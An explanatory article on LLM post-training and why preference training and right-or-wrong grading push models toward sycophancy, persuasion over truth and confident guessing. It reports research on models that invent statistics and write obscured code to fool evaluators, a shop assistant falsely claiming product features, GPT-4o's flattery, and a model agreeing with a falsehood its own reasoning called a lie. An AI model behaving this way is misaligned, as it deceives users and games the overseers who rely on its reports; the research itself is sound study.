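Lambert and Timbers attribute the method's spread partly to the cost and conflicts of reinforcement learning on many skills at once, and partly to its convenience for large organisations, whose teams can train specialist models in parallel. Nvidia used it twice for Nemotron 3 Ultra, with more than ten teacher models. Not every developer has adopted it. Microsoft trained three specialists for MAI-Thinking-1, had one model imitate their written reasoning, and finished with more reinforcement learning. For Kimi K2.5, the Chinese company Moonshot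 went from imitation to reinforcement learning on text and images, and does not mention this kind of distillation.

### Where human judgement remains

Human feedback can still influence the final model when it isn't the last training step, because the final student can copy a teacher trained on it. But the teachers' rewards depend less on human comparisons than they used to. For tasks that are hard to check, developers traditionally collected many human comparisons and trained a reward model on them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek dropped this kind of reward model. Instead, the model being trained also grades answers against rubrics and is trained to grade better. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. For helpfulness and safety, Xiaomi likewise used a language model to grade answers against detailed rubrics and reference answers.

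This matters for factual accuracy because each prompt goes to one teacher. A question about a library's Sunday hours would presumably go to a general teacher rather than the maths specialist. The student would then learn to answer it from a model trained on rubrics and graders' opinions, even if programs had checked every answer in the maths specialist's training.

Lambert said in March 2026 that training on human preferences continued, but was developing much more slowly than other parts of training and was no longer the industry's main focus.

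That describes the published recipes better than it can describe Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. Lambert and Timbers say that closed recipes in 2024 used many stages of RLHF, but their survey contains no recipe from Anthropic or Google, and none from OpenAI after InstructGPT. Lambert and colleagues noted in November 2024 that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, had released its post-training data. Lambert finds little published detail about the choice of prompts and reward models even for rejection sampling, in which Llama 3's reward model selected answers to imitate.

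To judge how human feedback affects a model's accuracy, an outsider would need to know not only that the company uses it, but also whether people or models labelled the comparisons, whether the raters could look facts up, and which training came afterwards. The open recipes can't provide these details for a closed model, whose developer may order the training steps differently.

RLHF is therefore no longer the standard final step in the published recipes. InstructGPT ended with RLHF, and Llama 3 also ended with training on human comparisons but used DPO instead of reinforcement learning. In most of the 2026 recipes described here, the last step is distillation from models that were trained with rewards, and in others it is reinforcement learning. These recipes don't show whether RLHF is the last step for the current models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

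## How preference training favours agreement and persuasion over truth

A user asks a chatbot whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that the answer is probably yes. Muscle does not turn into fat, but a model may say yes because the user seems to expect it. This is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use this example in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and work out when preference training makes such answers more common.

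### When training increases agreement

Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the probability of agreement differs from the reference model's by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(A,\ e^{r/\beta}\big)$$

As before, a larger β means a stronger penalty (Shapira and colleagues use the letter for the inverse). The covariance is taken over the answers the reference model would give to the prompt. If agreeing answers tend to have higher values of exp(r/β) than corrections, the covariance is positive and training increases agreement.

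This follows because the optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β)/Z. The average of A therefore becomes the reference average of A × exp(r/β), divided by Z. Since Z is the reference average of exp(r/β), subtracting the reference average of A leaves the reference covariance of A and exp(r/β), divided by Z.

Because A is either 0 or 1, the change can also be written as

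$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}})}{Z}$$

where p is the share of the reference model's answers that agree, and each m is the average of exp(r/β) within that group of answers. Suppose the reference model says yes to the muscle question 40% of the time, agreeing answers score half a point more than corrections, and β is 0.5. Agreement rises to 64%. If the reference model had said yes only 1% of the time, the same gap would raise agreement to less than 3%. A model that reliably gives the right answer to begin with is much harder to push off it.

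When β is large, so that training is weak, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The change is then approximately

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)}{\beta}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

and agreement increases if agreeing answers score higher on average. With stronger training, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually persuasive, scores 3. Agreeing answers average only 0.3. At β = 5, agreement falls slightly, from 40% to 37%. At β = 0.5 it rises to 79%, nearly all of it in the persuasive form.

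Best-of-N selection follows the same rule, with N × U^(N−1) in place of exp(r/β)/Z. Here U is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than the given answer.

### Where the gap in scores comes from

Optimisation amplifies a gap that the scores already contain. When the scores come from a reward model, Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to the comparisons in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. For each such pair, let P be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. The bias is the average of the log-odds:

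$$B = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\ln\frac{P}{1-P}\right]$$

If raters' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula and the data are unlimited, the average score gap equals B. If the preferences don't fit, B guarantees a gap in the same direction only when it exceeds a margin of error.

B can be negative even when raters choose the agreeing answer most of the time. Suppose they choose it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is absurd. Overall they choose it 54% of the time, but B is about −0.1 because the near-unanimous rejections in the tenth pair weigh heavily in B.

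Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they hold the same false belief. In human preference data, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that raters were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. So raters can value truth and still favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is largest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person's misconceptions then influence both.

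Researchers have measured how often reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's previous one. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting them. Three public reward models, with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions, and this share was similar for all three reward models.

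On most prompts, the corrections scored higher. Shapira and colleagues split the prompts by whether agreement or correction scored higher, then applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before.

The 30–40% figure is less certain than the direction of these changes. The agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, so the reward models may have been responding partly to an encouraging tone. Also, not every prompt contains a false belief; in one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue.

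The same algebra gives a correction. A developer can subtract a penalty λ from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief, where

$$\lambda = \max\!\left\{0,\ \beta \ln\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right\}$$

In the example with the persuasive answers, λ is 0.86 and agreement falls from 79% back to 40%. Among policies that don't increase agreement, the penalised policy has the smallest KL divergence from the unpenalised optimum, so it changes as little else as possible. The penalty can't bring agreement below the reference model's level.

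The penalty is hard to apply. A developer needs a program that detects agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit that program's mistakes. The developer also has to know which users are wrong, because a penalty on every prompt would punish the model for agreeing with people who are right. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

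### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behaviour to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift.

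A made-up example shows how a fairly small change in the weights can reverse what the model learns. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.3 points above an agreeing answer, while users' ratings score it 1 point below. With 90% of the weight on the primary signal, the correction leads by 0.17 points. With 70%, the agreeing answer leads by 0.09, which at β = 0.1 multiplies its odds by about 2.5.

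People who press thumbs-up have usually written the prompt themselves, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the most bias. But OpenAI called its explanation of GPT‑4o's sycophancy an early assessment, and it reported no comparison with a version trained without the ratings. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said only that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

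The pre-launch tests had the same weakness as the reward. A small group of users liked the new version, and OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and sided with the users. It later said this was the wrong decision and that it was adding such a test.

### Errors that become more convincing

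The users in that episode could notice the flattery, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied errors that are harder to notice. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs. They asked people to judge 250 outputs from before the training and 250 from after it.

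For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed that people checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its task.

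| Task | Source of the reward | Change in approval, all outputs | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed in any of the three settings. To keep the comparison fair, the last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

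The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more believable. In one case it made up economic statistics to support a wrong answer about open-access journals, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The programming model learned to write tangled code with fewer separate functions, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program for the same task passed 58.3% of the official tests but had an error that was easy to find.

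The evaluators were trying to judge correctly. They earned more for correct judgements, used their full three minutes on the reading questions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the earlier one. But the reading passages were about 5,000 tokens long, which would take most people a quarter of an hour to read. With more time, the evaluators might well have caught more errors.

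Giving the people who supply the training data more time may not be enough, though. People with no time limit judged similar arguments, and the model trained on their judgements still became more misleading. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the problem comes from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

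### Claims and beliefs in a simulated shop

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned this idea into a measurement. For each statement, they recorded the model's claim y, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", and a belief p, which is the probability the model gave to "true" when asked about the same fact in a multiple-choice question. The Bullshit Index is

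$$\text{BI} = 1 - |\mathrm{corr}(p, y)|$$

Suppose a model's beliefs about four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two are true and the others false, the correlation is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it also claims that the third is true, the index rises to 0.35. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score near 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs. Its correlation would be negative, however, which distinguishes it from a sincere model.

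Liang and colleagues applied this to small Llama models that they had trained with RLHF to satisfy users immediately. The models worked as assistants in a simulated shop, where the customer could see only the prices and had to ask about everything else. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the feature the customer wanted in the cheapest product. This is how often the 8-billion-parameter model claimed that the product had the feature:

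| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three situations were equally common, so these figures also show how far customers could trust a "yes". The share of the model's positive claims that were supported by the information it had fell from about 73% before RLHF to about 39% afterwards, while the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

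The model's measured beliefs changed far less than its claims, and the index rose by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had stopped committing itself to reporting the facts, rather than become confused about them. Their measure of belief is also an answer from the model, in a different format, so it is indirect evidence of what the model represents internally.

The model also paltered, meaning it misled customers with true statements, such as by praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. It did this much more often after RLHF, and each instance harmed the customer's eventual choice nearly twice as much as before.

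The experiment's design favoured these large effects. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, the reward was immediate satisfaction, and the customer had no way to check a claim before rating it. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios for assistants in other roles, paltering and unverified claims rose by only about 8 and 9 percentage points. A language model labelled the misleading answers, and the human judges who checked its labels often disagreed with one another. The shop experiment shows how misleading this kind of training can make a model when customers reward good news, but not how misleading developers' own training has made theirs.

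### When human feedback makes models more truthful

The usual counterexample is InstructGPT, which invented content about half as often as GPT-3. OpenAI also published figures for the model between the two, which had only imitated contractors' answers:

| | GPT-3 | After imitation | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with invented content | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

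Imitation produced the whole drop in invented content, and RLHF undid part of it. Answer length may be one reason. In a separate test, of toxic language, Ouyang and colleagues suggested that the imitation-only model might be giving very short answers, which would also leave less room for invention. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular myths, imitation didn't help, but RLHF doubled the score. So RLHF made this model more truthful about such myths, but the model's drop in invented content is poor evidence that RLHF reduces invention.

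The good and bad cases differ partly in whether raters can recognise the truth. Many people know that a popular myth is false, or can quickly look it up. The customer in the simulated shop couldn't see the product, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators couldn't read the whole passage. It also matters whether the true answer is welcome, which it often wasn't in the shop.

Invented content rose during InstructGPT's preference training even though raters can check a summary against the prompt. The instruction to put helpfulness first and gaps in the data may both have contributed. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories and attributed some of them to experts. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model accepted false premises because few of its training prompts contained them. They expected that collecting more such prompts would largely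 fix the problem.

### Sycophancy before preference training

If preferences were the main cause of sycophancy, it should appear mostly when preference training begins. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three small models whose developers had released a version from each training stage. In one test, they took maths and medicine questions that the model had answered correctly and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer when a user objected. In another, they gave the model a user's views on politics, philosophy or language research and counted how often it agreed.

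| Test | Model | Base | After imitation | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
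| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

On a third test, which scores replies to requests for personal advice, sycophancy rose from 41–53% in the base models to 75–84% after imitation. Across the nine combinations of test and model, preference training raised the score in only four, by an average of 4.2 points.

In the table, imitation made all three models more likely to side with a user's opinion but less likely to abandon a correct answer. The base models were the most sycophantic on facts, although their behaviour in conversation is hard to interpret. Olmo 3's agreement with opinions rose most after preference training, in a final stage that used verifiable rewards and also covered general chat.

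Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations associated with sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets were imitation datasets. They acknowledge that this evidence is suggestive and doesn't establish a cause.

This is good evidence that sycophancy doesn't come from preference training alone, but weaker evidence about human preferences. GPT-4o labelled the preferences for Tülu 3, and the developers used DPO or a similar method rather than a reward model with PPO. If another assistant wrote some of the imitation data, its own preference training could have influenced the answers. The results are consistent with Shapira and colleagues' theorem, under which preference training can reduce sycophancy when corrections score higher.

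### Current models under pressure

How sycophantic current models appear depends heavily on the test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested recent models with short, simple probes, such as a false premise or a single objection, and found no sycophancy in 22 of 24 combinations of model, probe and prompting method. The samples were tiny, and the paper concludes that the probes were too easy. One of the same models, Claude Haiku 4.5, was also tested on ten forum posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, and it accepted the poster's framing half the time.

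*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied much more pressure. It used 100 questions with a false assumption built in. A language model played a user who believed the assumption and never gave way, making a new argument in every message for up to 25 turns. The researchers recorded a collapse when the model being tested stated the false claim as a general truth in its own voice.

| Model | Collapsed within 5 turns | Collapsed within 25 turns |
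|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

The figures include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model didn't give the correct position even at the start. When the user pressed a social stereotype instead of a false fact, the models collapsed less often, in 20% to 62% of cases within 25 turns. Emotional appeals were the tactic most strongly associated with a weakening position.

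Few real users would argue for 25 turns about how traffic lights detect cars, so these rates reflect a stress test more than everyday behaviour. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the answers, including its own. A person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers far more models, 102 from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. It uses a less strict measure, counting the considerations for and against the user's position in each model's first reply. Every model gave more supporting considerations than opposing ones, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. The user may be right, so these counts show a common leaning toward the user's position, not how often the models made false statements. None of these tests can show which stage of training produced the behaviour.

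### Indifference or lying

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that RLHF makes models indifferent to truth rather than making them lie. A liar has to track the truth in order to hide it, but a model can be rewarded for making a good impression without tracking the truth. In one of DeVilling's examples, a model with no access to a clock gives the exact time in Tokyo. It admits that it can't know the time only after the user questions the answer. DeVilling is describing what training rewards and doesn't attribute beliefs or intentions to the model.

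The example fits DeVilling's argument, but the preferences behind RLHF do encode some truth, contrary to what DeVilling holds. Reward models pick out accurate answers far more often than chance, and raters penalise errors they notice. Even in the simulated shop, where training made the model's claims depend much less on the facts, some dependence remained. The trained model described the feature as missing in 25.8% of the cases where it was missing, compared with 5.8% of the cases where the model had no information about it.

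Some of the collapses Tang and colleagues observed look more like lying. Among models whose written reasoning they could read, that reasoning still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the collapses they analysed. In one conversation, a user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal and maintained this for several turns, then agreed with the user at the twelfth. Its reasoning at that point described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how a model arrives at an answer, so this doesn't establish what the model believed.

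The two errors call for different remedies. DeepSeek V4 Pro already had the right answer about traffic lights, so a reward for stating it under pressure could have helped. The model asked for the time in Tokyo didn't have the answer, so its only truthful reply was that it didn't know.

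## Why models guess when they do not know

Models often guess when the only truthful reply is "I don't know". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, and all three gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek replied "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

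Researchers disagree about why models guess when they do not know. Some trace the guessing to pretraining, others to right-or-wrong grading, imitation of example answers, or RLHF itself. More than one explanation can be right, because such a guess usually requires both a gap in the model's knowledge and a failure to abstain.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a base model will state falsehoods after pretraining even if every document it learned from is true. The proof compares writing a true text with judging whether a finished text is valid, which seems easier.

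In the judging task, half of the texts are valid ones from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from all plausible errors. Any language model can act as the judge. Let |V| be the number of valid texts and |E| the number of possible errors. The judge accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. Then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

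where err is the probability that the model writes an error and err_judge is the share of texts it misjudges. The last term, δ, measures calibration in a narrow sense. It is the difference between how often training texts fall above the cutoff and how often the model's own texts do.

The factor of 2 arises in both of the ways a text can be misjudged. Each false text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, and the judge accepts it only if the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as large. Valid texts that the judge rejects are twice as common in training as in the test, because valid texts make up only half of the test. A calibrated model writes texts from below the cutoff about as often as they occur in training. The valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest of what it writes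 from below the cutoff must be errors.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If δ were large, multiplying the probabilities of all texts above the cutoff by a common factor would lower the training loss, and a flexible enough model would learn to do this.

How many errors this implies depends on how hard the answers are to judge. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can tell "Greetings" from "Greatings". Birthdays follow no such pattern, so if the training text never gives a person's birthday, the model can do no better than a coin toss at judging a proposed date. If 20% of the training distribution consists of answers about people whose birthdays the model hasn't seen, it will misjudge about 10% of the test, and doubling that gives an error rate of about 20%.

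Nobody can directly count the facts that a training set lacks, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate their share from the facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birds in a naturalist's log belong to species that she has recorded only once, the chance that her next bird will be a new species is also about 20%. Kalai and colleagues apply this to N training examples, of which a share s state a fact that appears nowhere else. For birthdays, where 364 dates are wrong, they prove that with at least 99% probability

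$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The paper summarises this as an error rate at least as high as s, the share of facts seen once, but that is a good approximation only for large samples. With s at 20% and δ at zero, the bound is 18% for 100 million examples but less than 8% for one million. The paper's supplement describes a calibrated model that memorises every answer in the training set and guesses at random about everything else. With enough data, its error rate is almost exactly s, so nobody could prove a much higher bound.

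The theorem assumes that the training text is true, that users' prompts resemble the training prompts, and that there is only one way to write each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail. The theorem also assumes that the answers are random and independent of one another. This is reasonable for birthdays, but a model could partly infer a library's opening hours from those of other libraries.

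The theorem's most important assumption is calibration. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, but it would be badly calibrated. Obituary writers know the date of death, and a base model learns to give a date about as often as obituaries do, even for people it has never read about. Adding abstentions to the training text doesn't remove the problem, because the theorem already allows for them. Post-training can break the calibration, and Kalai and colleagues think it should. So the theorem helps explain why base models invent facts, but not why assistants still do after post-training.

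*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested this relationship in controlled simulations. Hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations, which is consistent with the theory.

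Models are notorious for making up references, even though publications tend to appear in many places, such as CVs, journal pages and other papers' references, so rarity doesn't explain these errors well. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. They similarly attribute mistakes in counting letters to the fact that models process tokens rather than letters.

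### Right-or-wrong grading

Many post-training methods reduce hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it persists partly because of how developers score models. On most tests, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better for the score whenever p is above 0. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, raises the expected score.

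Now suppose that each wrong answer costs L points. The expected score of a guess is

$$p - (1-p)\,L, \qquad \text{which is above zero only if} \qquad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

For a model that has a 30% chance of being right, this gives:

| Penalty L | Guessing pays above | Expected score of a guess at p = 0.3 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | Guess |
| 1 | 50% | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 | Abstain |
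| 3 | 75% | 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8 | Abstain |

If an answer has a 30% chance of being correct (p = 0.3), abstaining scores better on average once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.43 points. A grader can create the same incentive without penalties by giving L/(1+L) points for an abstention, where L is the penalty being replaced. For example, giving 0.75 points for "I don't know" encourages the same choices as a penalty of 3 points.

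*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that guesses when it does not know to a student guessing in a hard exam. A later version of the paper examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench might give any credit for admitting uncertainty. On WildBench's ten-point scale, an answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" could still score lower than a partly false answer.

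Benchmarks can encourage guessing without changing a model's parameters, because developers choose data, algorithms and finished versions partly by benchmark scores, and a version that guesses more will score better. If a program gives the same scores as rewards during reinforcement learning, as in the earlier GRPO example, training pushes the parameters directly toward guessing.

Penalizing errors can reverse how two models rank. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher. If each correct answer earned 1 point and each error lost 1 point, o4-mini would score about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

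Kalai and colleagues then tested whether accuracy scores discourage a simple remedy. They had four frontier models answer every SimpleQA question twice and judge whether the two answers were consistent. The final reply was the first answer if the model judged them consistent, and "I don't know" otherwise.

| Model | Correct, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
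| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For Gemini 3 Pro, the check removed about two errors for every correct answer it lost. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still reject the check for all four models. The error rates are calculated from the published scores with penalties of 0 and 1, so rounding may have shifted them by a point.

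The researchers repeated the test with the scoring rule stated in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. When the rule gave half a point for abstaining, equivalent to a penalty of 1, the check improved every model's score. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.46 to 0.55 on the penalty scale and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. When the rule gave credit only for correct answers, the check raised accuracy by one or two points instead of lowering it.

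That last result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had changed the check. When the scoring rule made abstaining pointless, they had each model pick the better of its two answers if the answers disagreed, instead of abstaining. The open rubric made this possible by showing the model which rule applied, but the original check still harms accuracy.

Stating the rule also changed the answers when there was no check. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to make its best guess. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

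The experiment shows that accuracy scores make an effective remedy look worse, but not that any developer has rejected one for this reason. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained on most of these questions and scored lower on accuracy than o4-mini, so the incentive evidently isn't decisive. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state how serious an error would be for them, and that their three categories (correct, incorrect and abstain) leave out useful replies such as "I would guess".

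### Imitation of answers the model could not know

John Schulman argued in an April 2023 talk that supervised fine-tuning, which comes before any of these rewards, can teach a model to make things up. According to The Decoder, he divided hallucinations into wrong guesses and a kind of pattern completion, in which the model fails to express uncertainty, fails to question a premise or continues an earlier mistake. Goldberg's *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) sets out the argument about fine-tuning in more detail.

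When a model has to answer a question from memory, the effect of training it on a contractor's example answer depends on whether it already has the fact in that answer. If it does, it learns to use what it has. If it doesn't, it may simply memorise the answer, which does little harm. But developers want the model to generalise from its examples, and this kind of example teaches it to give specific answers without any basis. The contractor can't tell which facts the model has, so the dataset will contain both kinds.

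During reinforcement learning, some of the answers the model makes up will be right by luck, but most will earn low scores, so over time it should learn to rely on the facts it has or to abstain. Goldberg notes that training can't reward abstentions if the model never produces any. He suggests first training the model to imitate examples of abstention, then giving high scores to correct answers, fairly low ones to abstentions and strongly negative ones to errors, though he admits that this is hard to get right.

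Reinforcement learning can undo the habit of guessing only if the reward favours abstaining over a wrong guess. Scoring answers only as right or wrong doesn't do this, and raters who can't check an answer may prefer the wrong guess.

Goldberg applied the argument to training open models on ChatGPT's answers. The student model learns to state facts that it lacks but its teacher has. It also learns to decline questions that the teacher declined for lack of a fact, even if the student could have answered them.

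On tasks like summarising, the InstructGPT model trained only by imitation invented content less often than the one trained with RLHF. The facts in these tasks are in the prompt, so the figures are not evidence for or against an argument about answers from memory.

In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on facts new to it made it give wrong answers to questions it had previously answered correctly. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced this result and looked for the cause. They asked a model each question repeatedly to find facts it always got right and facts it never got right. They then trained the model on 8,000 of each and tested it on other facts it had always got right.

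Within its first two passes through the training data, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters learned the question format and answered 93% of the test questions correctly. Its accuracy then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unfamiliar facts. When the researchers left those facts out, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

A second experiment points to a different cause from the one Schulman proposed, although the first might seem to confirm his account. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries invented places belonged to. Some of the places had names like "Bergadena", made from pieces of real city names, and others had random codes. Both sets trained the model to answer questions about things it had never heard of, so a learned habit of answering should have reduced accuracy by similar amounts. With a million invented facts, the city-like names reduced accuracy on real places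 by 39 points, while the codes reduced it by no more than 4.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the new facts interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way. Learning that the invented place Bergadena is in Greece can lead the model to put Milan there too. With 10,000 new facts, the damage grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the invented names became more similar to real cities in the model's internal representations. A KL penalty that kept the model's outputs close to those of an earlier version cut the original 15-point loss to about 2 points.

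But these experiments count only wrong answers to questions that the model used to get right, whereas Schulman and Goldberg were concerned with questions that it could never answer. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) addresses that concern more directly. Models' wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tended to resemble the responses paired with unfamiliar examples in their fine-tuning data. This suggests that developers could teach a model to abstain by changing those responses to "I don't know", and it supports Schulman's view that models learn how to handle unfamiliar questions from the examples they imitate. Unfamiliar facts in fine-tuning data may therefore both cause errors on questions that a model used to get right and teach it to guess when it does not know the answer.

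### Preferences for confident answers

Diogo Almeida, one of the InstructGPT researchers, blames RLHF for hallucination. In *What's next after RLHF?*, a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Almeida (2026) praised pretraining for compressing the knowledge of the internet and said the problem lies in how developers bring that knowledge out. He called hallucination "intrinsic" to optimising for human preference. He argued that a reward model can easily detect and penalise an answer that sounds unsure, which pushes the policy towards sounding confident whether or not it is right.

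Almeida gave the example of a user who sent ChatGPT a recording of fart noises and asked what it thought of the music. ChatGPT described it as an eerie, atmospheric piece. In his view, a model that doesn't know the answer will tend to give the answer people are likely to prefer.

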